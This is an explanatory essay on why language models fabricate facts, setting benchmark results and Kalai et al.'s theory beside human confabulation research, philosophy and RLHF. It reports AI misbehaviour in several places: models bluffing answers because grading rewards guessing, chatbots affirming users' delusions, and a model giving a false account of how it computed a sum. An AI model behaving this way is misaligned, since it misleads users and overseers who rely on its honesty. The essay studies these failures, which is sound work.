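# Feedback from people, the world and other AI systems as a check on what language models make up

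## How does a language model come to state things that are false?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Language models state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones. Researchers mostly call this "hallucination", but the word fits badly because it comes from the study of perception and a language model perceives nothing. "Fabrication" is a plainer word for a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact.

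*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of models stating falsehoods about its first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year, and none of the titles or years was correct.

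People do something similar when they confabulate, which is psychologists' term for giving false memories or explanations without intending to deceive. But if someone makes up a friend's birthday, the friend soon corrects them, and if they misremember where the stairs are, they may fall. A language model also gets corrections of a kind during training. How much these corrections can achieve, and whether other AI systems can supply them where people are too few or too slow, depends first on what causes the false statements.

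### Where feedback enters training

Developers make a language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. The model learns to predict a very large body of text, as training adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the words that actually follow. Nobody checks the model's statements for truth at this stage. Training corrects it only for poor predictions, so it learns to predict the false sentences in the text along with the true ones.

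The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to imitate example answers. People apply their judgement before this training, when they choose what goes into the examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This feedback can come from people, the world or other AI systems. People can compare answers, but they cannot read everything a model writes in training, so developers usually fit a second model, the reward model, to a sample of their comparisons and use it to score answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Feedback from the world can be a result that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. An AI system can also compare or score answers in place of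 people, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Researchers often call everything after pretraining "post-training". Both stages are part of a slower cycle in which developers test their models on public benchmarks and build the next model to score higher. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame for fabrication on that cycle, but their account begins with pretraining.

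### Errors from perfect data

Language models repeat some of the many falsehoods on the internet. But Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, prove that a base model would fabricate even if every sentence in its training data were true.

The proof is about models that come close to matching the distribution of their training text as a whole, which is the purpose of pretraining. A model could avoid errors entirely by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting random documents from an error-free collection, but it would not match that distribution.

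Start with the set of all plausible strings of text and divide it into the valid strings, V, and the errors, E. Write |V| and |E| for the number of strings in each. The quantity of interest, err, is the probability that the model generates a string from E. Now set a different task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a string and must say whether it is valid. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution and are therefore valid; the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as such a classifier. Take the probability that the model gives to the string, and answer "valid" if it exceeds 1/|E| and "error" if it does not. Write err_iiv for the share of verdicts that are wrong. Then

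err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ (delta), measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the data at the threshold. It is the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives to all strings it rates above 1/|E| and the total probability of those same strings in the training distribution.

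The inequality follows from the two mistakes the classifier can make, accepting an error or rejecting a valid string. Since the test is half errors and half valid strings, 2·err_iiv is the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid test strings it rejects. Suppose it accepts a tenth of the errors. Each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must generate one of them more than a tenth of the time. Suppose it also rejects a fifth of the valid test strings. Then a fifth of the training distribution lies below the threshold, and the model puts a fifth of its own probability there too, give or take δ. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to other errors. In total, the model errs at least three tenths of the time, minus |V|/|E| and δ.

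A model could escape the bound if it were badly calibrated, with a large δ. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about three in ten of the days with a 30% forecast. Pretraining works against bad calibration because its standard objective, the cross-entropy loss, is high when the model gives low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave the strings above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling them all down or up would lower the loss, and δ equals the steepness of the loss under that rescaling. Training moves down this slope and so drives δ towards zero, which makes a base model's fabrications in this sense a by-product of a good statistical fit. The data that Kalai and colleagues reprint for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration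 after it.

### The birthday case

The bound is strongest for facts that follow no pattern. A model that has read enough text seldom misspells, because spelling has rules, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict another person's. For birthdays that never appeared in the training data, the Is-It-Valid classifier can do no better than chance, so err_iiv is about one half and the bound is nearly one. This means that when the model does name a date, it is almost always wrong.

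Nobody can count the facts that a collection of text leaves out, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing. In any sample, the share of observations that are the only one of their kind is roughly the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has about a one in five chance of belonging to a new species. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should fabricate answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. That 20% estimates how much the data missed, and the model won't necessarily get those particular birthdays wrong.

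The full theorem also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, and it subtracts some corrections from the 20%. One is 2/|E|, or about half a percentage point for birthdays. Another is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, or about one and a half points for a hundred million examples. This leaves a lower bound on the error rate of 18% minus δ, which holds with 99% probability. Kalai and colleagues also show that a perfectly calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20%, so the bound is close to the best that calibration allows.

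Base models also make errors for reasons other than unlearnable facts. Some models are bad at a particular task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models receive text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. No computer can fulfil some requests, such as decrypting a securely encrypted message. Some prompts look unlike anything in the training data. Training data also contain errors and half-truths, which models copy, so actual error rates should be higher than the theoretical minimum.

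### Why guessing survives later training

All of this concerns base models. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that every language model must fabricate, and they describe a system that could not: a database of fixed questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. Post-training could in principle move a model some way towards such behaviour, though the model would become less calibrated in the technical sense above. They argue that post-training has not moved models further because of how the field scores them.

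Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero. If a model assigns a 30% probability to its best answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 points, while abstaining scores 0. However unsure the model is, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher on average than a model with the same knowledge that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point rubric, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains fabrications.

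Students bluff in written exams for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, whereas a language model spends its whole life in the exam hall. Some exams have dealt with the problem by deducting points for errors, among them India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, and the proposal for language models is the same. Choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence p then expects

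p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from an answer, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, a slip). The model that is 30% sure now expects 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from its guess and does better to abstain. At 75% confidence the expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, and at 90% it is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9, and a threshold of 0 restores ordinary grading.

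Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in research on fabrication. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should include the confidence threshold, so that a single model can do well at every threshold, and that the penalties should go into the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on. Another specialised test of honesty would change little while dozens of prominent leaderboards still favoured guessing.

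This part of the case is weaker than the theorem about base models. It shows which behaviour earns the higher score, but not how closely training follows benchmark scores or how much of the fabrication in finished models comes from that. It also assumes that a model's confidence is some guide to whether it is right, but a model that is 95% sure of a false date will answer under any of these scoring schemes.

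### Errors on facts that the model has

Some false statements, such as a wrong birthday, come from gaps in the model's information. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies errors on facts that a model can state correctly when asked directly. The researchers picked pairs of scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles. For each pair, they had Google's model Gemini write a biographical paragraph that fit both scientists, then a decisive fact that ruled out one of them. The model under test was given the two names and the description, and had to choose which scientist it described without web access. It also answered separate questions about the decisive fact alone, once for each scientist, which showed whether it had the information.

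Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. More reasoning before answering helped some models a great deal. The error rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 23.90% to 6.22%, while GPT-5.2 improved by only 1.5 percentage points and Gemini got slightly worse.

Plain ignorance explains few of these errors. Depending on the model and its settings, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of them, and both incorrectly in at most 5.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low setting got both facts right for about three quarters of the questions but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. When Hu and colleagues put the two profiles into the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no such errors, and the worst made them 3.38% of the time.

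Hu and colleagues explain this through competing associations. Suppose a model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein fits the description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but the link between "special relativity" and "Einstein" is so common in the training text that it can outweigh the "not". Another of their examples, which requires no specialist knowledge, is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because short distances are associated with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this type, four models chose the tempting wrong action in 3.6% to 36.4% of cases.

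Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, which is evidence against a general preference for famous names. If an association causes the errors, it must be a narrower one, between a person and a particular award, post or field. That an association is involved at all is an inference, because Hu and colleagues could see neither the training data nor the internal workings of the models. They also designed the questions to be confusing and gave the models no option to abstain, so their percentages don't show how often models make these errors in ordinary use. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have improved its own score.

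The finding fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues better than it may seem to. Their general inequality applies whatever causes the classifier's mistakes, and a model that has the facts but combines them badly will also misclassify. Only their birthday argument depends on facts being missing from the data.

### What feedback could remove

Models learn to guess from feedback that gives no credit for abstaining, so different feedback should be able to weaken the habit. Feedback can also reduce falsehoods copied from the training text, provided that whoever gives it is better informed than the people who wrote the text. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has already reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in model outputs.

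However many answers people or machines rate, their feedback will not teach a model the millions of obscure facts missing from its training data. Correcting a wrong birthday fixes only that answer, because one person's birthday carries no information about another's. Feedback can at most teach the model a general policy of abstaining from such questions or looking up the answers. Similarly, feedback cannot enable a model to decrypt a message when the computation is too hard, but it can reward the model for admitting that it can't.

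The errors that Hu and colleagues found lie somewhere between. The information is in the model, so training can draw on it, and reasoning alone already removes many of the errors. But they are hard to detect. Hu and colleagues tried several automatic detectors on the answers of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and scored each on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors that look for signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers, scored between 0.53 and 0.58, hardly better than chance, because the model was often confidently wrong. A checker that compared the answer with the profiles of both scientists scored 0.987. The comparison is uneven because that checker was given the correct information, but it suggests that feedback on such errors needs evidence from outside the model.

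### How often current models fabricate

Published rates range from a few per cent to more than eighty, largely because they are rates of different things.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model can recall without any tools. Its original 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and came from academic and industry sources. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the AI benchmarking company where the researchers work, removed the questions that had become too easy. The current version, v1.1, consists of the remaining 3,000.

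The "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaves out every question that the model got right. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The lowest rates are 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. When these models don't get a question right, they nearly always abstain or give a partial answer. A low rate is no evidence of wide knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name.

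Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, behaves quite differently. It has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the questions it did not get right, which is its fabrication rate. The 12% is useful for estimating how often an answer will be false, and the 57% for judging what the model does when it lacks the answer.

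Its predecessors illustrate the tradeoff between guessing and abstaining. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, with fabrication rates of 72.6% and 63.6%. That is 23.8 wrong answers per hundred questions for the newer model and 22.0 for the older. The newer model gave nearly two more right answers per hundred and nearly two more wrong ones, so right answers minus wrong ones came to about 43 for both.

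The best-scoring models have become much better at abstaining. In November 2025, the lowest fabrication rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and some of the most knowledgeable models of the time had rates more than three times as high. The lowest rate is now 4%, but the questions have changed, so the comparison is rough. The company's overall ranking of models also now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding fabrication, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that declined every question would therefore get a third of the test's available credit, whereas right-or-wrong grading would give it none. This is a modest version of what Kalai and colleagues asked for, in a ranking that developers watch.

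Long answers with sources are a harder test. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model, acting as the user, generates two follow-up questions, and the model under test must support its factual claims with citations. An automatic judge then picks out individual claims and finds the cited sources, reading them in full where possible. It counts a claim as fabricated if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge instead looks for software packages and functions that do not exist, and fails the whole answer if it finds one.

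Without web search, the average rate ran from 53.8% to 85.1% across the models tested. With it, the best result was 30.2%.

| Fabrication rate on HalluHard (%) | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning, with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
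| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

These models date from late 2025 and have since been replaced, so the exact rates are probably out of date. On the research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still had content that the source did not support. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper is real, but it requires the questions to have answers that do not change over time.

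A claim without support in its source may still be true, so HalluHard's rates are not strictly rates of falsehood. The judge can also be wrong. Two graduate students checked about 120 claims by hand, and the judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time about whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time about the content. The students agreed with each other about the content 92.5% of the time.

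Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and fabricate on the obscure ones, probably because the invented titles were absent from the training data, while the obscure works appeared just enough to make a guess seem worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues describe this incentive to guess, which implies that models are most likely to fabricate about things they have barely learned.

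In the three fields with citations, fabrication became more common as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later ones, because the model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier mistakes. The simulated user was told to ask a natural next question, but was not told to check citations or object to them.

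## What keeps people from making things up?

When people talk for long, their listeners usually question some of what they claim. A colleague may ask where a figure comes from, or a sister may remember the holiday differently. There is plenty to question, because both healthy adults and patients with brain damage invent memories and reasons without noticing.

### Invented reasons and invented memories

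Some of the clearest cases of confabulation come from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Gazzaniga (1998) explained in *Scientific American* that the left half processes what lies to the right of a person's gaze and controls the right hand, and the right half does the reverse. In a test he describes on the Planetary Society's website, the left half of a patient's brain received a picture of a chicken claw and the right half a snow scene. The patient pointed to matching pictures, a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The left half, which produced the patient's speech, had no information about the snow. When the experimenter asked about the shovel, the patient said you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

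Patients with damaged memories can even act on what they invent. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an artery in her brain burst. She believed she worked there and kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Most such beliefs come from real habits, and the patients make up stories to justify what they do.

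Healthy people also confabulate, mainly when somebody questions them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned these words when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

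Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer a plausible cause for their choices from general beliefs about what influences people, rather than observing the real cause. They are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. The two psychologists acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that in other studies a cause people named may have mattered more than the one being tested. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests knowledge of what caused a decision, not awareness of making it. Still, the stockings were identical, so any difference in quality that a shopper saw was imaginary.

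In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no research programme was continuing its work. Johansson and Hall had by then devised a cleaner test. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

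### How the mind checks a memory

People imagine things, so they need some way to tell what happened from what they only thought about. In *Fact and fantasy*, Johnson, Taylor and Raye (1977) varied how often people saw each item and how often they had to recall it. The more often people had recalled an item, the more times they believed they had seen it. Johnson and Raye later named the process of telling the two kinds of memory apart "reality monitoring".

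*Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, including Johnson, 2017) explains how people tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Memories aren't labeled with their source, so the mind infers it from their features. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and a stronger sense of place and time, while memories of imagined events keep more traces of the mental effort that produced them. This inference can fail when an imagined event has the sensory detail of a real one. For example, people who imagine words in another speaker's voice are more likely to think later that they heard that speaker say them than people who imagine the words in their own voice.

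A slower check compares the memory with other information. A person may doubt the memory if someone else who was there gives a different account, or trust it more after finding a train ticket in a coat pocket. Social correction and world feedback come in during this slower check, after a quick judgement that needs neither.

The quick judgement is biased towards mistaking imagined things for real ones. Garrison and colleagues presented 45 people with familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes leaving out the second word for them to imagine. When people later misjudged the source of a word, they more often took an imagined word for a presented one than the reverse. Imagination seems to use much of the same neural machinery as perception, according to *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*. Feeling sure does not guard against the error either. In related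 experiments on perception, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) reached the conclusion in their title, *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*.

Schnider proposes that another check operates even earlier and depends on learning from disappointment. His patients looked through a series of pictures and had to say which ones repeated. They then did the same task with the same pictures, ignoring the previous run. Healthy people found this easy, but the confabulating patients increasingly said a picture had repeated in the current run when they had seen it only in an earlier one. In healthy people, the brain's electrical activity differs between the two cases after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the person recognises the picture.

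The area at fault, at the base of the frontal lobes, contains many nerve cells that fire when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Monkeys with damage there keep choosing an object that no longer brings a reward. Schnider's group found something similar when patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The confabulating patients learned the rule as well as other patients with amnesia, but had more trouble switching after the target stopped appearing where they expected it. The psychiatrist at the hospital never found the patients she was looking for, and the lawyer never found her judges, but neither woman could learn from these daily contradictions.

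### Correcting every error

Some patients who confabulate improve when feedback is complete and hard to dispute. In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) studied 20 people in Granada, Spain, who had been confabulating for at least three months. Ten had nine treatment sessions over three weeks, while the other ten spent three weeks on a waiting list. In each session, patients learned twelve items, such as words, news stories and family photographs, then tried to recall them immediately and again after ten minutes. After each attempt, the therapist told them about every error and presented the original items again as proof. The therapist also advised them that "not answering is better than guessing", whereas right-or-wrong grading trains a language model to guess.

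Before and after the three weeks, both groups did three test sessions without feedback, on material that did not appear in the treatment.

| Average per patient | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting list, before | Waiting list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

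Treated patients confabulated less, and not just because they answered less often. Their correct answers nearly doubled, so they must have been able to retrieve many of the right memories. Triviño and colleagues report effect sizes (Cohen's d, the change divided by the spread of the scores) of 2.85 for confabulations and 1.25 for correct answers, where 0.8 counts as large. These figures compare patients' scores before and after treatment, so they also include any benefit from practice or from a therapist's attention. Relatives reported improvements at home as well. All ten treated patients had been acting on false beliefs before the treatment, and afterwards only one still did, sporadically.

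Each group had only ten patients, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the allocation was not random. The head of the department first assigned patients in sequence and later by address, putting those from the city of Granada on the waiting list. The therapist knew who was in which group. Half of the waiting-list patients left hospital early, but the table includes them because they left after their second test. The other five then had the treatment, and their average fell to 11.0 confabulations, which is encouraging but comes from a very small group.

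Other research doesn't answer the question yet. *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services* (Brooks, 2022) found 13 studies of psychological and social treatments and rated most of them poor to moderate in quality. *Interventions for confabulation* (Francis, MacCallum and Pierce, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about 11 studies. The Granada team has completed a replication with 57 participants, but its ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Neuropsychological Rehabilitation of Spontaneous Confabulation*, gives no results. Neither of the replication's two comparison groups includes people who confabulate, so it cannot repeat the comparison with untreated confabulators.

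Triviño and colleagues also write that unsystematic feedback seems to reinforce confabulations. Relatives argue with the patient only some of the time, they rarely have proof available, and the patient may trust them less than he or she trusts a therapist. When challenged, patients often invent another story to defend the first. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because it assigned nobody to receive unsystematic feedback. Confrontation may also not suit every patient. Brooks describes a 19-year-old who became less distressed and agitated when his carers avoided contradicting him bluntly and showed curiosity about his stories instead.

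### Correction in ordinary talk

Friends interrupt far more often than a therapist does, though they can't probe every point as a therapist can. Mark Dingemanse and colleagues studied recorded conversations in twelve languages from eight families for their 2015 paper *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. On average, a listener signalled a problem for the speaker to fix about once every 1.4 minutes. Linguists call this conversational repair. All twelve languages used the same three kinds of request: a general "Huh?", a question about one part of the sentence, such as "Who?", and a guess for the speaker to confirm, such as "You mean Tuesday?" Listeners tended to choose the most specific kind they could, which left the speaker less to repeat.

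Most repair in conversation fixes problems of hearing or understanding, so it can leave a false statement uncorrected if the listener understood it. But repair also makes speakers say exactly what they mean, which makes their claims easier to check.

Deciding whether to believe the claim takes a further skill, which Dan Sperber and colleagues called "epistemic vigilance" in a 2010 article of that name. They argue that people could not have come to depend so heavily on communication if they had believed whatever they heard, since speakers are sometimes mistaken or dishonest. Listeners therefore consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. Even four-year-olds prefer to learn new words from someone who has named familiar objects correctly. Vigilance also gives speakers a reason to check a story before they tell it, because they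 lose credibility when listeners catch them saying something false.

Societies rely partly on institutions to keep people from making things up. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* calls courts, universities and the media "our cultural frontal lobes" because they employ judges, scientists, auditors and journalists to separate fact from invention.

### Can there be mistakes without other people?

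All of this assumes that a claim is right or wrong before anyone responds to it. Two well-known philosophical arguments suggest that without correction there would be no difference between being right and seeming right.

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued against the possibility of a private language in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). His example is a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The man can't define "S" in ordinary words, and nobody else could find out what it refers to. If he writes "S" on Monday and again on Thursday, his only evidence that the sensation is the same is that it seems the same, and it would seem so even if his memory had deceived him. Whatever seems right to him counts as right, and Wittgenstein concluded that the word "right" then has no use. He compared checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the same morning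 paper to check that its contents are true.

A. J. Ayer replied in 1954 that every check ends in an act of recognition that a person simply trusts. Someone checking a train time has to recognise the figures in a printed timetable or the words of a friend they ask. If people can rely on recognition in these cases, Ayer saw no reason why the man with the diary could not rely on it too.

Part of Wittgenstein's point still holds despite this reply. A person who misreads the timetable may miss the train, while nothing could ever conflict with the entry "S". But such a conflict doesn't require other people. A castaway who calls a berry safe and then falls ill learns from the illness that he was wrong. The argument therefore supports the need for some independent check, which the world can often provide.

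Donald Davidson argued that thought requires interaction with other people as well as with the world. In essays such as "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), he asked what makes a child's word "cow" refer to cows. A chain of causes runs from the animal through the light to the child's eye and nerves, and nothing in the child's response picks out one link of that chain. An adult who reacts to both the animal and the child makes it possible to pick out the cow, because lines drawn from the child and the adult to the causes of their responses cross there. Davidson called this "triangulation". Sooner or later the child will call a horse a "cow" and the adult won't. Davidson thought that such mismatches give a speaker the idea of error, and that nobody can have beliefs without the idea that a belief may be false.

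Tyler Burge disputes this in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). The science of perception already explains how a solitary animal can perceive distant objects. Its visual system corrects for distance and lighting, so an approaching predator looks nearer, not larger, even though its image on the retina grows. Such a system can also get things wrong without a second animal to interpret it. Davidson could answer that an animal may be wrong without having any idea that it could be. That is a more modest claim about how creatures come to understand error, and it would need support from studies of children and animals.

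Neither argument makes truth depend on other people's agreement. A wrong birthday is still wrong if nobody objects. But Wittgenstein's newspaper example shows a real difficulty for any speaker, human or not, who can check a claim only against other claims from the same source.

### When other people agree with the mistake

Other people are a useful check only if they don't share the mistake. In 2003 Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed pairs of people a crime filmed from two different angles, and both members of each pair believed they had seen the same film. After talking it over, 71% of them reported at least one detail that they could have known only from their partner. The discussion had given them false memories, which a more sceptical partner might have helped to correct.

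Epistemic vigilance gives little protection in a group that shares a false belief, because the claim fits what listeners already think and comes from people they trust. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and they followed the actors about 37% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, people made about a quarter as many of these errors. A single dissenter can therefore greatly reduce conformity, but a group that shares a false belief may not have one.

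A person alone with a chatbot may have no one to contradict them, since training tends to make chatbots agreeable. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy, where a friend would probably have contradicted her. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication, but the delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped taking it. The case can't show that the chatbot caused her illness, because she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

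Tests suggest that her chatbot was not unusual for its time. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight language models on sixteen scripted conversations in which the user grows steadily more delusional. On a scale from 0, for bringing the user back to reality, to 2, for amplifying the delusion, the models averaged 0.91. Newer models have since replaced them.

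Careful reasoning may not be enough to protect the user. In 2026 Kartik Chandra and colleagues published a mathematical model of a perfectly rational person who talks to a chatbot that favours agreeable answers. The person mentions a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the person reasonably becomes a little more confident and says so. Over many rounds, the person can become nearly certain of something false. This can happen even if the person knows that chatbots flatter, and even if the chatbot states only true facts, because it can select the ones that fit the suspicion. The model shows that this is possible, but not that it is common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but did not say how many of them the chatbot had made worse.

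### Are people and language models alike in this?

Language models most resemble people who confabulate in their behaviour. In 2023 Beren, an AI researcher, argued on his blog that "confabulation" is the right word for what the models do, because they too fill a gap with a plausible story without intending to deceive. He compared them to people with extreme amnesia. Schnider's patients sometimes remembered living through events that they had only talked about, much as the models in the HalluHard test repeated false references from their own earlier answers.

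Models also invent reasons for their answers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Like the shoppers with the stockings, it gave a plausible explanation that did not match what had happened.

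In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus considers such likenesses superficial. He argues that people say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think, whereas a language model produces true and false sentences by the same statistical process. He also claims that models never check facts, which is out of date now that many can search the web. But his main point is a fair warning that a remedy that works in people may not work for the same reason in models. People use reality monitoring to separate memories of events they perceived from memories of things they imagined. A model that has learned from text has no memories of perceived events, so such a process would have nothing to separate.

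Conversation may also work differently for people than for language models. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that human speakers rely on "common ground", a shared understanding of the world that they update as they talk, and that language models have no stable representation of it. Worden bases the claim about models on how they are built, not on an experiment, and models do often revise an answer when a user objects.

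People and language models differ more clearly in what happens after someone objects. After their nine sessions, the patients in Granada made fewer errors, even on material the treatment had not covered. Talking to a language model does not change the model itself. Some products save notes for later conversations, but those notes can also be false. If a user corrects a wrong birthday, the correction holds for that conversation, but the next user may get the same wrong date unless the developer trains the model on the correction.

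## What do human ratings correct, and what do they make worse?

Developers can make people's judgements last beyond a single conversation by training the model on them, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and video games, and two OpenAI studies then helped make it a standard part of training chatbots. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to almost any request a user might type and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

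### From ratings to a trained model

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields more data for the effort because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

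Developers then fit the reward model, a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, the score r, for each answer. The scores have to predict the raters' choices through this formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

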